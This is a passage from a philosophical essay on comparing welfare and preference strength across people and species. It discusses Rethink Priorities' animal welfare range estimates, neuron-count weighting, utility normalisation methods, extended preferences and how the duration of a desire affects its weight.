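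Other writers think the amounts are real. Feldman holds that a person's happiness at a moment is the sum of how pleased and displeased the person is about various things, though Feldman adds that he would not take the numbers very seriously. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues from evolutionary fitness that happiness has a scale of the kind Knutsson doubts. A report from the Happier Lives Institute on people's ratings of their own lives treats it as uncontroversial that feelings have a cardinal structure. Its author worries instead about whether equal steps in a person's ratings reflect equal differences in feeling, and whether a step means the same amount for different people.

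Ordinary judgments give these replies some support. Most people who have had all three would say that a kidney stone exceeds a toothache by far more than a toothache exceeds a bruise. That comparison seems meaningful, which it would not be if pain were purely ordinal. Knutsson could answer that these people are judging how bad the pains are, without detecting any amount of pain. That would still be enough for the doctor, who only wanted to know how bad the pains were. But such judgments help much less in comparing pains between minds, because nobody has felt both a woman's pain and a dog's.

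If Knutsson is right, utilitarians would have to rely on rankings alone. Under one ordinal version of utilitarianism, which he takes from Joseph Mendola, people should improve the worst moment of experience that anyone will have. They would prevent a kidney stone before any number of bruises, so they wouldn't need to work out how many bruises equal a kidney stone. Russell Hardin, who also defends an ordinal theory, admits that his theory often has no implications for what to do.

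### Evolution and the body

People who look after animals have to compare their welfare even though philosophers disagree about how to do it. Browning's *Welfare comparisons within and across species* gives the example of someone who has to choose between improving conditions for one lion and for ten lungfish. Animal welfare scientists can measure how each animal is doing by its own standards, but they have no established way to compare the results. If a stress hormone rises further in one animal than in another, the first may feel worse, or its body may release more of the hormone for the same feeling. The data fit both explanations, so any comparison has to assume that the animals are alike in some respect.

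Muehlhauser (2018), in *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, considered several features that might affect how much an animal's experience counts, including its duration, intensity and unity, and doubted that a definitive set of weights for different species was possible. Jason Schukraft's report for Rethink Priorities, *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species* (2020), examined intensity alone. He began with the functions of pleasure and pain, which carry information about what helps or harms an animal, let it weigh hunger against the fear of predators, and help it learn. People born unable to feel pain almost always die young.

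Some people think that insects, if they feel anything, feel only the faintest pleasures and pains. Schukraft finds this hard to reconcile with evolution, since a barely noticeable pain would do little to make an animal avoid injury. A natural reply is that a feeling only has to be strong relative to the animal's other feelings. If all of a beetle's sensations are faint, a slightly stronger one may be enough to make it run. Schukraft answers that strong motivation and intense feeling normally go together, and that anyone who thinks insects evolved to have the first without the second should explain how.

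The reply seems stronger than Schukraft allows. Imagine two beetles that are exactly alike except that every feeling is ten times as strong in one as in the other. If each acts on whichever of its own feelings is strongest, they will behave the same way and leave the same number of offspring. Natural selection would then favor neither, so we could not use it to work out which kind of beetle exists. A beetle with many decisions to make might need to distinguish more levels of feeling, but it could do this with finer steps instead of a wider range. So Schukraft's argument rules out very faint ranges only if motivation depends on the absolute strength of a feeling.

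Schukraft gives a similar argument against ranges that contain only extremely strong feelings. Severe pain distracts people and can incapacitate them, so an animal constantly in severe pain would make bad decisions. This argument does not rule out a range that runs from mild to terrible, which an insect would need for its worst pain to be worse than a human's. Tomasik suggests that a pain can overwhelm a tiny brain, but Schukraft replies that there is little evidence that intensity depends on the proportion of an animal's pain neurons that are firing.

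An animal's behaviour can mislead us about how much pain it feels. Predators prefer injured prey, so prey animals have evolved to show few signs of injury. They may hide their pain or feel less of it, and a sheep that stands quietly on a broken leg looks the same in either case. Humans may have evolved in the opposite direction. Barbara Finlay and Supriya Syal argue that some things came to hurt people because their cries brought help. Physiology is also hard to interpret. Fish from temperate waters have nerve endings that respond to damaging heat sooner than those of tropical fish, but this difference concerns when pain begins, not how bad it becomes.

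Schukraft found some recent evidence that fast brain rhythms in the gamma band track the intensity of pain in humans and other mammals, but he concluded that there is no good measure of intensity across species. Greater intelligence could make pain more or less intense, so it does not settle the matter either. A woman with an abscess may dread what the dentist will find, but she also knows that the pain will end, and a dog may have neither thought. Since mammals have similar brain systems for emotion and behave in similar ways, Schukraft thinks it more reasonable to suppose that other mammals have roughly the human range of intensity than that humans have a much wider one. On this evidence, the executor should assume that the dog's tooth hurts about as much as his own would.

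### Rethink Priorities' estimates

Rethink Priorities later estimated the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species as fractions of the human range. Because it assumed hedonism, this meant comparing how intense the animals' best and worst feelings can be.

The researchers started from several theories of what pleasure and pain are for, like those Schukraft used. On these theories, intensity might vary with how complex an animal's representations and decisions are and how rich its emotions are. The researchers then listed more than a hundred traits that might indicate such differences. These included parental care and reversal learning, which is the ability to stop doing something that no longer brings a reward and do something else. They searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species and recorded how likely the animal was to have it, or "unknown" if they found nothing relevant.

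Next they built several models to turn the traits into welfare ranges, because combining so many findings raised difficult questions of method. They left some models out of the final estimates, including one based on just-noticeable differences and one they thought people could accuse of favouring animals. They ran the rest many times with values drawn at random from the probabilities, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, which produces a spread of results.

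They adjusted this spread to account for the possibility that some animals may have more experience per minute than humans. A possible sign of this is the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady to an animal. Schukraft had estimated about a 40% chance that, under ideal conditions, this speed roughly tracks the rate of experience, so the researchers gave it only partial weight. They also reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing. The table gives some of the results, with the human range as 1.

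| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The chicken's 0.332 means roughly that a chicken's best and worst feelings are a third as intense as a human's, after a discount for the chance that it feels nothing. It does not mean that one person is worth three chickens. The discount explains much of the gap between some species. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical note for the project, gives a median probability of sentience of 0.904 for chickens and 0.328 for carp. As a rough guide, dividing the median welfare ranges by these probabilities gives 0.37 for the chicken and 0.27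 for the carp. So the researchers seem to think that if carp feel anything, they may feel it nearly as intensely as chickens do.

The spread matters a great deal in practice. In an example from Rethink Priorities, moving a hen from a conventional cage to a cage-free barn improves her welfare by a quarter of the distance between neutral and her worst possible state. If her range is 10% of a human's, and both ranges extend equally far above and below neutral, a year of this improvement is worth 0.025 of a year of healthy human life. Forty hens would then together gain as much as one person gains from a healthy year. Using the table's estimates of her range instead, the number of hens needed is about twelve at the median, about five at the 95th percentile, and two thousand at the 5th percentile.

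The researchers were surprised that bees came out above salmon, and they find it implausible. They kept the result because bees are impressive animals, the ranges overlap a lot, and every adjustment they considered seemed arbitrary. But scientists have studied some animals much more than others, and missing evidence lowered an animal's estimate in the models. Rethink Priorities also found that scientists rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and know least about many of the emotional traits. The shortage of negative findings may push the estimates up, which the organisation thinks could justify cutting them by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%.

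A more basic problem is that a list of traits gives a ratio of intensities only if someone decides how much intensity to infer from having half of them. An animal with half of the human traits might have pains that are just as intense as ours, or a hundredth as intense. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot independently check their estimates. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* proposes having a panel of experts weight the traits and score the quality of the evidence. This would make the choices less arbitrary, but the experts would have nothing to check their weights against either.

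In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer announced a revised version of the work, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which he edited for Oxford University Press. The basic method did not change, and the book's estimates combine three models, with 60% of the weight on one that adds up traits, 30% on one based on features of the nervous system, and 10% on one that gives all animals the same range. In 2025 Fischer said that Rethink Priorities now endorses the book's figures instead of the earlier ones. On his page for the book, he describes the results as tentative and a proof of concept. He is most willing to defend the non-numerical claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains that aren't much less intense than human ones.

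### Counting neurons

Many people would rather count neurons, since the counts are fairly objective and exist for many species. A simple version of the idea is

welfare range = (animal's neurons ÷ human neurons)^k

where the exponent k determines how quickly the range shrinks as brains get smaller. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. If k is 1, so that the range is proportional to the number of neurons, the chicken's range is about 1/390 of a human's. If k is 0.5 it is about 1/20, and if k is 0.19 it is about a third, close to the median in the table. For a shrimp with 86,000 neurons, the same three exponents give a millionth, a thousandth and about a fourteenth.

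Neuron counts don't determine which exponent to use, so the formula is much less objective than it looks. The total is also a doubtful measure, because many neurons control muscles or process sights and sounds. Adam Shriver, who examined the proposal for Rethink Priorities, found no straightforward evidence or compelling argument that differences in neuron counts reliably predict the abilities that matter for welfare. Rethink Priorities adds that some ways of using neuron counts would raise its estimates for invertebrates, though most people who propose using them expect the opposite.

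A defender of using neuron counts to measure moral weight could argue that more neurons produce a bigger experience, as Trammell proposes, or that they produce several conscious subjects in one brain. Rethink Priorities left the second idea out of its calculations because it considered it too controversial. Either idea would be a reason to use neuron counts even if a chicken's pain were as intense as a human's.

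### Without hedonism or equal status

The estimates represent moral weight only for someone who accepts both hedonism and the unitarian view. Objective list theorists will think the estimates leave out much of what makes human lives go well. On a list like the one in Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, acting autonomously, gaining knowledge and creating valuable institutions all add to welfare, and a chicken can do little of this. Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting hedonism might reduce its estimates for animals by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most theories. A two-thirds reduction would lower the chicken's estimate from 0.332 to about 0.11.

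That limit depends on how important the other goods are. Suppose chickens have none of them. If pleasure and pain make up a third of the human range, the chicken's figure falls by two thirds. If they make up only a tenth, it falls by nine tenths, to 0.033. An admirer of Mill might well think a tenth is about right.

Someone who holds the hierarchical view instead of the unitarian one would also multiply by status. If a chicken has a tenth of a human's status, 0.332 becomes 0.033 even if hedonism is true, and 0.011 with the two-thirds reduction. Neither adjustment implies that the hen's pain is less intense. Rethink Priorities considers the hierarchical view very hard to defend, but accepts that someone who holds it could reasonably discount the estimates.

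## What preference strength is and how it could be compared

Rethink Priorities' estimates compare how intensely animals feel, but a desire theorist would want to know how strongly they want things, such as how much a hen wants to leave her cage. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* says most desire theorists think that the more strongly people want something, the more they benefit from getting it. Whether strength should count in this way is a separate question from what strength is. The woman wants the gravestone repaired more than anything else money could buy, and the dog probably wants its tooth to stop hurting more than it wants anything else. The executor can't tell from these rankings which wish is stronger.

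### Pull, urgency and rank

People may call a desire strong because it strongly motivates them to act. A smoker who walks two miles through the rain for cigarettes has a strong desire in this sense, and an observer could measure its strength by how far he is willing to walk.

People who call a desire strong may instead mean that it feels urgent. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* (2025) discusses the view that a desire is as strong as the feeling that accompanies it. This view fits hunger and sexual desire well, since the feeling is often the most noticeable thing about them.

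A desire can also be strong because its object ranks high among the things a person wants, and the risks she would take to get it show how high. If she would risk her savings for a small chance of one thing but wouldn't risk ten pounds for the same small chance of another, she wants the first more.

A very thirsty man has a strong desire for water in all three senses, but a desire can be strong in one sense and weak in the others. Suppose a man gets out of bed eleven times a night to check that the gas is off. After years of this, he feels hardly anything when he checks, and he isn't attracted to checking. He would take a pill that would probably stop the habit, even at some risk to his health. His desire to check has a strong pull, but it has little urgency and its object ranks low.

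A mother's wish for her grown son to be safe may be strong without being urgent. He lives abroad and is doing well, so on most days the wish does not cross her mind or move her to do anything. But she would refuse any gamble that offered her a better house at a serious risk to his life. In contrast, when a dieter craves a doughnut but walks past the bakery, his craving is urgent but weaker than his desire to lose weight.

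*Dimensions of Desire Strength* concludes that strength has several dimensions and that none of them is privileged. It adds two dimensions, how long a desire lasts and how often it returns. The woman has had her wish for thirty years, while the dog has had its wish only since its abscess formed.

In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Baker considers someone who asks himself what he wants while deciding what to do. How strongly a desire motivates him and how intensely he feels it both seem relevant, but relying on them often leaves the answer indeterminate. For example, a dieter may feel the desire for a doughnut more urgently but be more motivated to walk on. If nothing else is relevant, there may be no fact about which he wants more.

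### What choices between gambles show

The ranking over gambles has the advantage of an exact theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Suppose the woman would most like the gravestone repaired, would next most like a new boiler, and would least like to get nothing. We can give the repair a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. To find the boiler's utility, we offer her a choice between the boiler for certain and a ticket that has a probability *p* of winning the repair and otherwise wins nothing. She will take the ticket if *p* is close to 1 and the boiler if it is close to 0. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.25, then

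u(boiler) = 0.25 × u(repair) + 0.75 × u(nothing) = 0.25

Going from the boiler to the repair adds 0.75 in utility, three times as much as going from nothing to the boiler. Her choices therefore determine the ratios between differences in utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions. She must be able to rank any two gambles, and her ranking must not be circular. If she prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to her as the middle one. And if she prefers one prize to another, she must prefer a gamble that offers the first to an otherwise identical gamble that offers the second. She will then choose as if she were maximizing expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

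As in the example of Peter and Paul, multiplying all her utilities by 100 changes only the unit, not how much she wants the repair. The repair then has a utility of 100 and the boiler 25, and she is still indifferent between the boiler and a 25% chance of the repair, because 0.25 × 100 = 25.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that philosophers and economists disagree about whether even one person's ratios of utility differences are also ratios of differences in welfare. The woman might want the repair more than five times as much as the boiler, yet choose the boiler over a 20% chance of the repair because she dislikes taking risks. Critics of the assumption that the ratios match include Sen, and its defenders include the philosopher John Broome.

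Comparing the strength of two people's preferences is harder still. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between her options matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between his matters to Bob. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* also finds that people's choices are not enough to compare the strength of their preferences.

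Measuring effort or money is not enough to compare the strength of different individuals' preferences. If one hen pushes a heavier door than another to reach a nest, she may want the nest more, or she may mind pushing less. Someone who offers £4,000 for a painting may want it less than someone much poorer who offers £400. Greaves and Lederman criticize economists who judge policies by whether the winners could afford to compensate the losers. They argue that this method tacitly relies on the very implausible assumption that an extra dollar makes the same difference to everyone's welfare, however rich they are.

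A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi might seem to help. Suppose that each individual ranks gambles in the way described above, that someone judging on behalf of them all does so too, and that the judge always respects their unanimous preferences. Harsanyi showed that the judge must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

But Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that the theorem does not determine the weights. Multiplying one person's utilities by 100 and dividing her weight by 100 leaves the total the same. Giving everyone a weight of 1 therefore has no definite meaning until we choose units for each person's utilities.

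### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi hoped to find the units in what philosophers and economists call extended preferences. For example, the executor might ask himself whether he would rather be the dog, with its preferences and its toothache, or the woman, with her preferences and an unrepaired grave in her family. One person's extended preferences rank the dog's situations and the woman's together. If they also cover gambles, such as an even chance of being the dog or the woman, they provide a common unit.

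Greaves and Lederman think it makes sense to prefer being someone else, even though nobody could be. A deluded man can believe that he is David Hume, and this is a mistake about who he is, not a belief that two different men are one man. If beliefs of this kind make sense, so do the corresponding preferences. A person can have such a preference without being confused about who he is, because people often prefer what they know is not so, as when someone who is ill would rather be well.

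The more serious difficulty is that people's extended preferences differ. Suppose Olga would rather be an academic who values learning, and Neil would rather be a banker who values money. Harsanyi argued that such disagreements would disappear if the descriptions of the lives included everything that causes the people living them to have their values. Greaves and Lederman, who take the example from Broome, reply that Olga's upbringing still affects how she ranks the lives. She can know exactly what made the banker love money and still not want to be someone who became like that.

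Olga may even prefer that, if she had a banker's preferences, she should not get what she wanted. This causes trouble for anyone who wants to derive welfare from everyone's extended preferences. Suppose Olga and Neil would each rather be in situation 1 than in situation 2, so each is better off in 1. But suppose everyone would rather be Olga in 2 than Neil in 1, and would rather be Neil in 2 than Olga in 1. If welfare follows preferences on which everyone agrees, we get a circle:

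Olga in 1 > Olga in 2 > Neil in 1 > Neil in 2 > Olga in 1

To avoid the circle, a defender of extended preferences could say that anyone who imagines being Neil must accept Neil's preferences about his own life. Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of handling this requirement creates problems. If the defender drops it, the theory may imply that a life Neil prefers for himself is worse for him, which contradicts the desire theory that extended preferences were meant to preserve.

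The defender could instead justify the requirement by saying that rational, informed people never prefer what they know to be worse. But if these people may still disagree about whether to be Olga or Neil, neither life can be better than the other, because then some of them would prefer the worse one. The lives can't be equally good either. In a country of millions, at least one person will disagree about almost any pair of lives, so almost no two lives would be comparable.

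Finally, the defender could say that ideally rational people would all have the same extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman object that this is circular, because it defines welfare by rational preferences and then counts preferences as rational only if they match welfare. They compare it to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that a rational person believes it, where being rational includes believing mathematical truths.

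### Giving every agent an equal say

Another approach compares preference strength using only the structure of each agent's own preferences. Range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule, sets each agent's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. Variance normalisation gives each agent's utilities the same variance, a measure of spread calculated as the average squared distance from the mean.

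The two methods can give different answers about what a group should do. Suppose two agents have to choose one of five options, A to E. Agent 1 cares only about A and has utilities of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Agent 2 has utilities of (0.05, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Both sets of utilities already have a range of 1, so range normalisation changes nothing and we can add the utilities for each option.

To equalize the variances, we divide each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Agent 1's utilities have a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16, so their standard deviation is 0.4. Agent 2's have a mean of 0.41 and a variance of about 0.132, so their standard deviation is about 0.364. A is then worth 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 to agent 1, and B is worth 1 ÷ 0.364, or about 2.75, to agent 2.

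| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 2.64 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.37 |

A wins if the agents' utilities are scaled to have equal ranges, and B wins if they are scaled to have equal variances. Agent 1's utilities are all at one extreme or the other, so they have a higher variance than agent 2's when the ranges are equal. Equalizing the variances therefore shrinks agent 1's utilities relative to agent 2's.

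MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer variance normalisation because they think it is the best way to give everyone an equal say. Since an agent who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the choice, they suggest measuring an agent's say by how far its utilities are from a flat list, in which every option has the same utility. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, agents have an equal say when their variances are equal, but if we use only the largest departure from the flat list, they have an equal say when their ranges are equal. A separate argument, which treats an agent's say as a kind of voting power and accounts for how much each decision matters to the voter, also leads to equal variances.

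They also describe a case in which range normalisation gives bad results. Their main subject is uncertainty between moral theories, but they expect their arguments to apply to people as well. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and nearly everything else is fine. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories are given the same range, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so her 1% confidence is enough to forbid it. A person who sorted every outcome into "fine" and "unacceptable" would have a similar advantage over people who make finer distinctions.

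Variance normalisation has its own problem, which is that adding a copy of an existing option can change the winner. Suppose someone adds an option F that copies C, so both agents give it 0. The standard deviations become about 0.373 and 0.366, and the totals are now 2.82 for A and 2.74 for B. Adding F makes A the winner, even though neither agent wants F. Range normalisation avoids this problem because copying an option never changes an agent's best or worst score. The Alignment Forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes indifference to cloned options among the properties it uses to compare such methods.

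MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this by normalising over all the choices an agent might ever face, weighted by their prior probability. A copy of C would then share C's probability instead of adding to it. They also do this because normalising separately for each choice can lead to picking A over B, B over C and C over A. The drawback is that hardly anyone knows where an option falls among all possible options. They accept this because they are trying to say what makes a choice correct, not to give people a procedure for choosing.

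It is also unclear whether any of these methods measures how strongly someone wants something. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three views that someone who uses one might hold. She might think that everyone's preferences have the same range of strength. She might think that some people have much stronger preferences than others, but that it would be unfair to let them dominate. Or she might think that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and that people need a common scale to reach an agreement. The method is meant to measure preference strength only on the first view. On the other two, it is meant to settle how much influence each person should have.

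### Hausman's argument

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the first claim, but only to reject the desire theory. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), he asks what follows if welfare is just the satisfaction of preferences and utility only indicates where an outcome comes in someone's ranking.

If each person's ranking gives only an order, we can compare people at the top or bottom of their rankings but nobody in between. Counting the alternatives above and below each person's situation doesn't solve this, because there is no single right way to count them, and there are infinitely many once gambles are included. Utilities with meaningful differences help only if they have an upper and a lower limit, since otherwise everyone is infinitely far from both ends.

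If there are limits, Hausman thinks the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare people, and he does not base this on fairness. Suppose Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings. Neither has any preference satisfaction, so neither can have less than the other. Now suppose Jill's preferences become exactly like Ira's while she stays at the bottom. She is now in the same position as Ira, with the same preferences. If that makes her as well off as he is, she must have been as well off before the change, because her own level of satisfaction has stayed the same.

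The rule nevertheless has implausible results. Suppose Ira and Jill live in identical cottages. Jill cannot imagine anything much better, and would trade the cottage for a gamble between the best and worst lives she can imagine only if the chance of the best were at least 80%. Ira can imagine far more splendid lives and would need only a 10% chance of his best. The rule puts Jill's welfare at 0.8 and Ira's at 0.1, so it counts Ira as much worse off just because he has a better imagination. Hausman concludes that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. He thinks the theory also fails if it uses extended preferences. If people would rather be Jill because they think she is better off, their belief explains their preference, so the preference cannot be what makes her better off.

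In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), Weintraub replies that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. She also questions his premise that a theory of welfare is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, because it could undermine other plausible theories too, possibly including hedonism, since it is hard to find a common unit for two people's pains.

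A desire theorist could also say that Hausman is measuring the wrong thing. Rossi (2011), in *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction*, argues against equating how far someone's preferences are satisfied with how strongly she prefers what she has. The two have different natural zeros. A preference has no strength when the person doesn't care either way, whereas satisfaction is at zero when she has the worst outcome in her ranking. Ira and Jill could therefore be equally unsatisfied at the bottom, while Ira minds much more. Hausman would answer that this brings in something other than preference satisfaction. That is true, but many desire theorists would happily include it, because they always thought that strength mattered.

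### Thermostats and feelings

Shulman and Bostrom argue that methods based only on the structure of preferences ignore what kind of mind has them. A digital thermostat could get the same weight as a psychologically complex being. Suppose we describe the thermostat as preferring the room to be at 20 degrees rather than any other temperature. On the zero-one rule, warming the room to 20 degrees is then as important as moving a woman from the worst life she can imagine to the best, and two thermostats set to 20 degrees would together outweigh her.

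The problem remains even if we exclude thermostats because they don't really want anything, as a commenter on an online summary of Hausman's paper says of bacteria, since the simplest creature that does have preferences would still count. If a bee wants nectar, the rule gives its best and worst outcomes as much weight as a person's. A hierarchist could multiply the result by the bee's lower status. This may be more plausible, but the difference would then come from the bee's status and not from how much it wants the nectar.

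Shulman and Bostrom also object that such methods leave out the emotional side of desire, which people use to judge how strongly they and others want things. Imagine two brothers who would make exactly the same choices between any two gambles. One lies awake hoping, and cries when he is disappointed. The other shrugs and makes another plan. Any method that looks only at their choices has to treat them alike, but most people would say that the first brother wants things more. Someone who thinks of strength purely as a place in a ranking could reply that he only feels more, and that neither brother would give up more to get what he wants. (Shulman and Bostrom also discuss setting the weights by bargaining power, which would favour the powerful.)

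### Psychological signs of strength

Greaves and Lederman suggest that desire theorists might do better to accept basic facts about how strongly different people want things. These facts do not depend on anyone's ranking. We seem to assume such facts when we say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her sister does. They think this idea is about as promising as using the structure of preferences, though few people have developed it.

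People could judge who wants something more by psychological signs, such as how tense someone is while she waits, how much of her attention the thing takes up, and how low she feels if she does not get it. These signs work quite well between friends, but they need calibrating, as Edgeworth's hedonimeter did. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* criticizes the hope that a physical gauge could measure utility as a thermometer measures a fever. It argues that the difficulty arises because there are different subjects, not because other minds are hidden.

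If two sisters show the same signs of desire, we can reasonably assume that their desires are equally strong, because their brains and upbringing are very similar. This assumption is less secure for a woman and a dog, and it would be hard to justify for a digital mind that nobody had designed to resemble an animal.

The choice of signs also depends on what we mean by strength. The dog whines, paws at its mouth and cannot settle, so its wish for relief is very urgent. The woman may think about the grave only a few times a year and feel only a quiet sadness. The dog's wish is probably stronger than her wish for the repair if strength means felt urgency, but hers is far stronger if it means persistence. Her choices between gambles show that she wants the repair four times as much as a boiler, but we can't use the boiler to compare her wish with the dog's, because the dog has no wish for one.

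## When a stronger preference gives a stronger claim

Suppose the executor somehow found a common scale and learned that the woman wants the gravestone repaired twice as much as the dog wants its tooth to stop hurting. He would still have to decide whether the repair would do her twice as much good as the operation would do the dog. Even if he decided it would, he might doubt that this gives her the stronger claim on the money.

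### Benefit in proportion to strength

On the standard desire theory, getting something benefits a person, and not getting it harms her, in proportion to how strongly she wants it. The woman's choices between gambles put the repair at four times the value of a boiler, so the repair would benefit her four times as much, provided that those choices measure the right kind of strength. A desire theorist works out how well off she is by adding up the strengths of her satisfied desires and subtracting those of her frustrated ones.

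This theory handles trade-offs within a life well. In an example from Heathwood, someone longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have become allergic to cherries. Suppose the desire for the pie has a strength of 6, and eating it would frustrate a desire of strength 8 not to feel sick and another of strength 5 to go hiking tomorrow. The pie is good in itself for this person, but eating it would satisfy a desire of strength 6 while frustrating desires with a total strength of 13. The theory can therefore explain why eating the pie would be a mistake without asking what the person would want if they knew about the allergy.

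The theory also lets people set their own priorities. Harsanyi, whom Heathwood quotes, thought that only a person's own wants can be the ultimate criterion of what is good for them. If a novelist knows what pleasure is like and would still rather finish her book, finishing it is plausibly better for her. The philosopher Peter Railton gave a related reason for tying welfare to desire, which is that whatever benefits a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to see how we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her.

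Railton's idea does not by itself establish the standard theory. An objective list theorist could agree that friendship benefits only people who care about it, but still think that a friendship someone cares about mildly does her more good than a sports car she craves. To reject this, a desire theorist has to add that each person's ranking determines how much things benefit her, as well as whether they do.

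### Desires that come and go

Desires get stronger and weaker, so the theory must also specify at what time a desire's strength counts. The simplest answer, which Mariqueo-Russell calls "simple concurrentism" in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (2023), is to use the desire's strength at the time the person gets what she wants.

Suppose a driver's desire to shout at another motorist has a strength of 9 and passes after a minute. A writer's desire to finish her book has averaged 5 over three years, but on the last afternoon she is tired and it is only 2. Simple concurrentism implies that shouting benefits the driver more than four times as much as finishing the book benefits the writer.

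Mariqueo-Russell instead proposes stability-adjusted theories, on which the benefit of satisfying a desire depends on its average strength over its lifetime and on how long the person has had it. Multiplying the two would give long-held desires too much weight. Three years contain about 1.6 million minutes, so finishing the book would be worth nearly 900,000 times as much as shouting. Mariqueo-Russell therefore suggests that each extra unit of time should add less than the one before.

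For example, we could give a desire that lasts one minute a duration score of 1, and add 1 each time the duration becomes ten times as long. Three years then scores about 7.2, and the benefits are:

shouting: 9 × 1 = 9

finishing the book: 5 × 7.2 = 36

The book is now worth four times as much as the shouting, and one tired afternoon makes almost no difference. But if we gave a score of 1 to a desire that lasts one second, the book would be worth only about 1.8 times as much. It is hard to see what could make one of these scales correct.

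If satisfying a desire benefits someone more the longer she has had it, then delay also seems to benefit her. Someone who wants to go for a run sometime today would benefit more by waiting until the evening. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for some desires, such as wanting to climb Everest before one dies, which may gradually become part of a person's sense of who she is. A thirsty man, however, should not put off drinking, because while he waits, his desires for relief from discomfort and for a drink right away are both frustrated. These replies work for thirst but not for the run, and it is hard to believe that an evening run is better for someone just because she waited.

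Suppose one person's desire rises steadily from 3 to 9 while another's falls steadily from 9 to 3. Both average 6, so under averaging, satisfying either after the same time brings the same benefit. This is another problem for averaging, because many people would expect the person whose desire rose to gain more. Mariqueo-Russell answers that getting what one wants often feels better when the desire is at its peak, and that people usually want to feel satisfied too. The person whose desire rose may therefore gain more because she satisfies both her original desire and her desire to feel satisfied.

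Heathwood suggested instead treating a desire that changes in strength as a series of momentary desires. Mariqueo-Russell objects that if each moment lasts a second, someone who wants to play football for ninety minutes gets 5,400 satisfactions, while someone who wants to reach the summit of Everest gets only one.

Counting duration would favour the woman over the dog. On the scale above, her thirty years score about 8.2, and the dog's week of toothache scores about 5. If their wishes were equally strong on average, her repair would be worth about 1.6 times as much as the dog's operation. This seems unfair to the dog, which could hardly have wanted its tooth to stop hurting before the pain started. A defender of the theory could reply that the dog's desire has been frustrated all week, and that this is already a harm.

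### Being moved without being attracted

If a preference counts for more the longer it lasts, one of Parfit's objections to the desire theory becomes more serious. He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug, so that the person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but going without for more than an hour would be agony. Parfit also provides a lifetime's supply, so the addict will satisfy a very strong desire every day for the rest of his life. Yet it is hard to believe that Parfit has done him a favour.

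Parfit suggested that desire theorists should look at people's preferences about their lives as a whole, since the addict may prefer a life with fewer satisfied desires and no drug. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, offers a different solution. He distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense of being disposed to try to get it from being genuinely attracted to it. On his account, only genuine attraction affects welfare, and its strength depends on how much the thing appeals to the person. Parfit's addict seems moved to take the drug without finding it at all appealing. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a similar man, who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees is off but doesn't care about hearing anything.

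The restriction also explains why getting something you would pay a lot for does not always benefit you much. Heathwood takes an example from Feldman in which Lois, who is visiting a museum, overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. She agrees, and not being eaten by a dinosaur ranks near the top of what she wants that day. She gets what she wants, but her day is no better than if she had never heard the remark. Heathwood attributes this to her feeling little or nothing about such a remote possibility.

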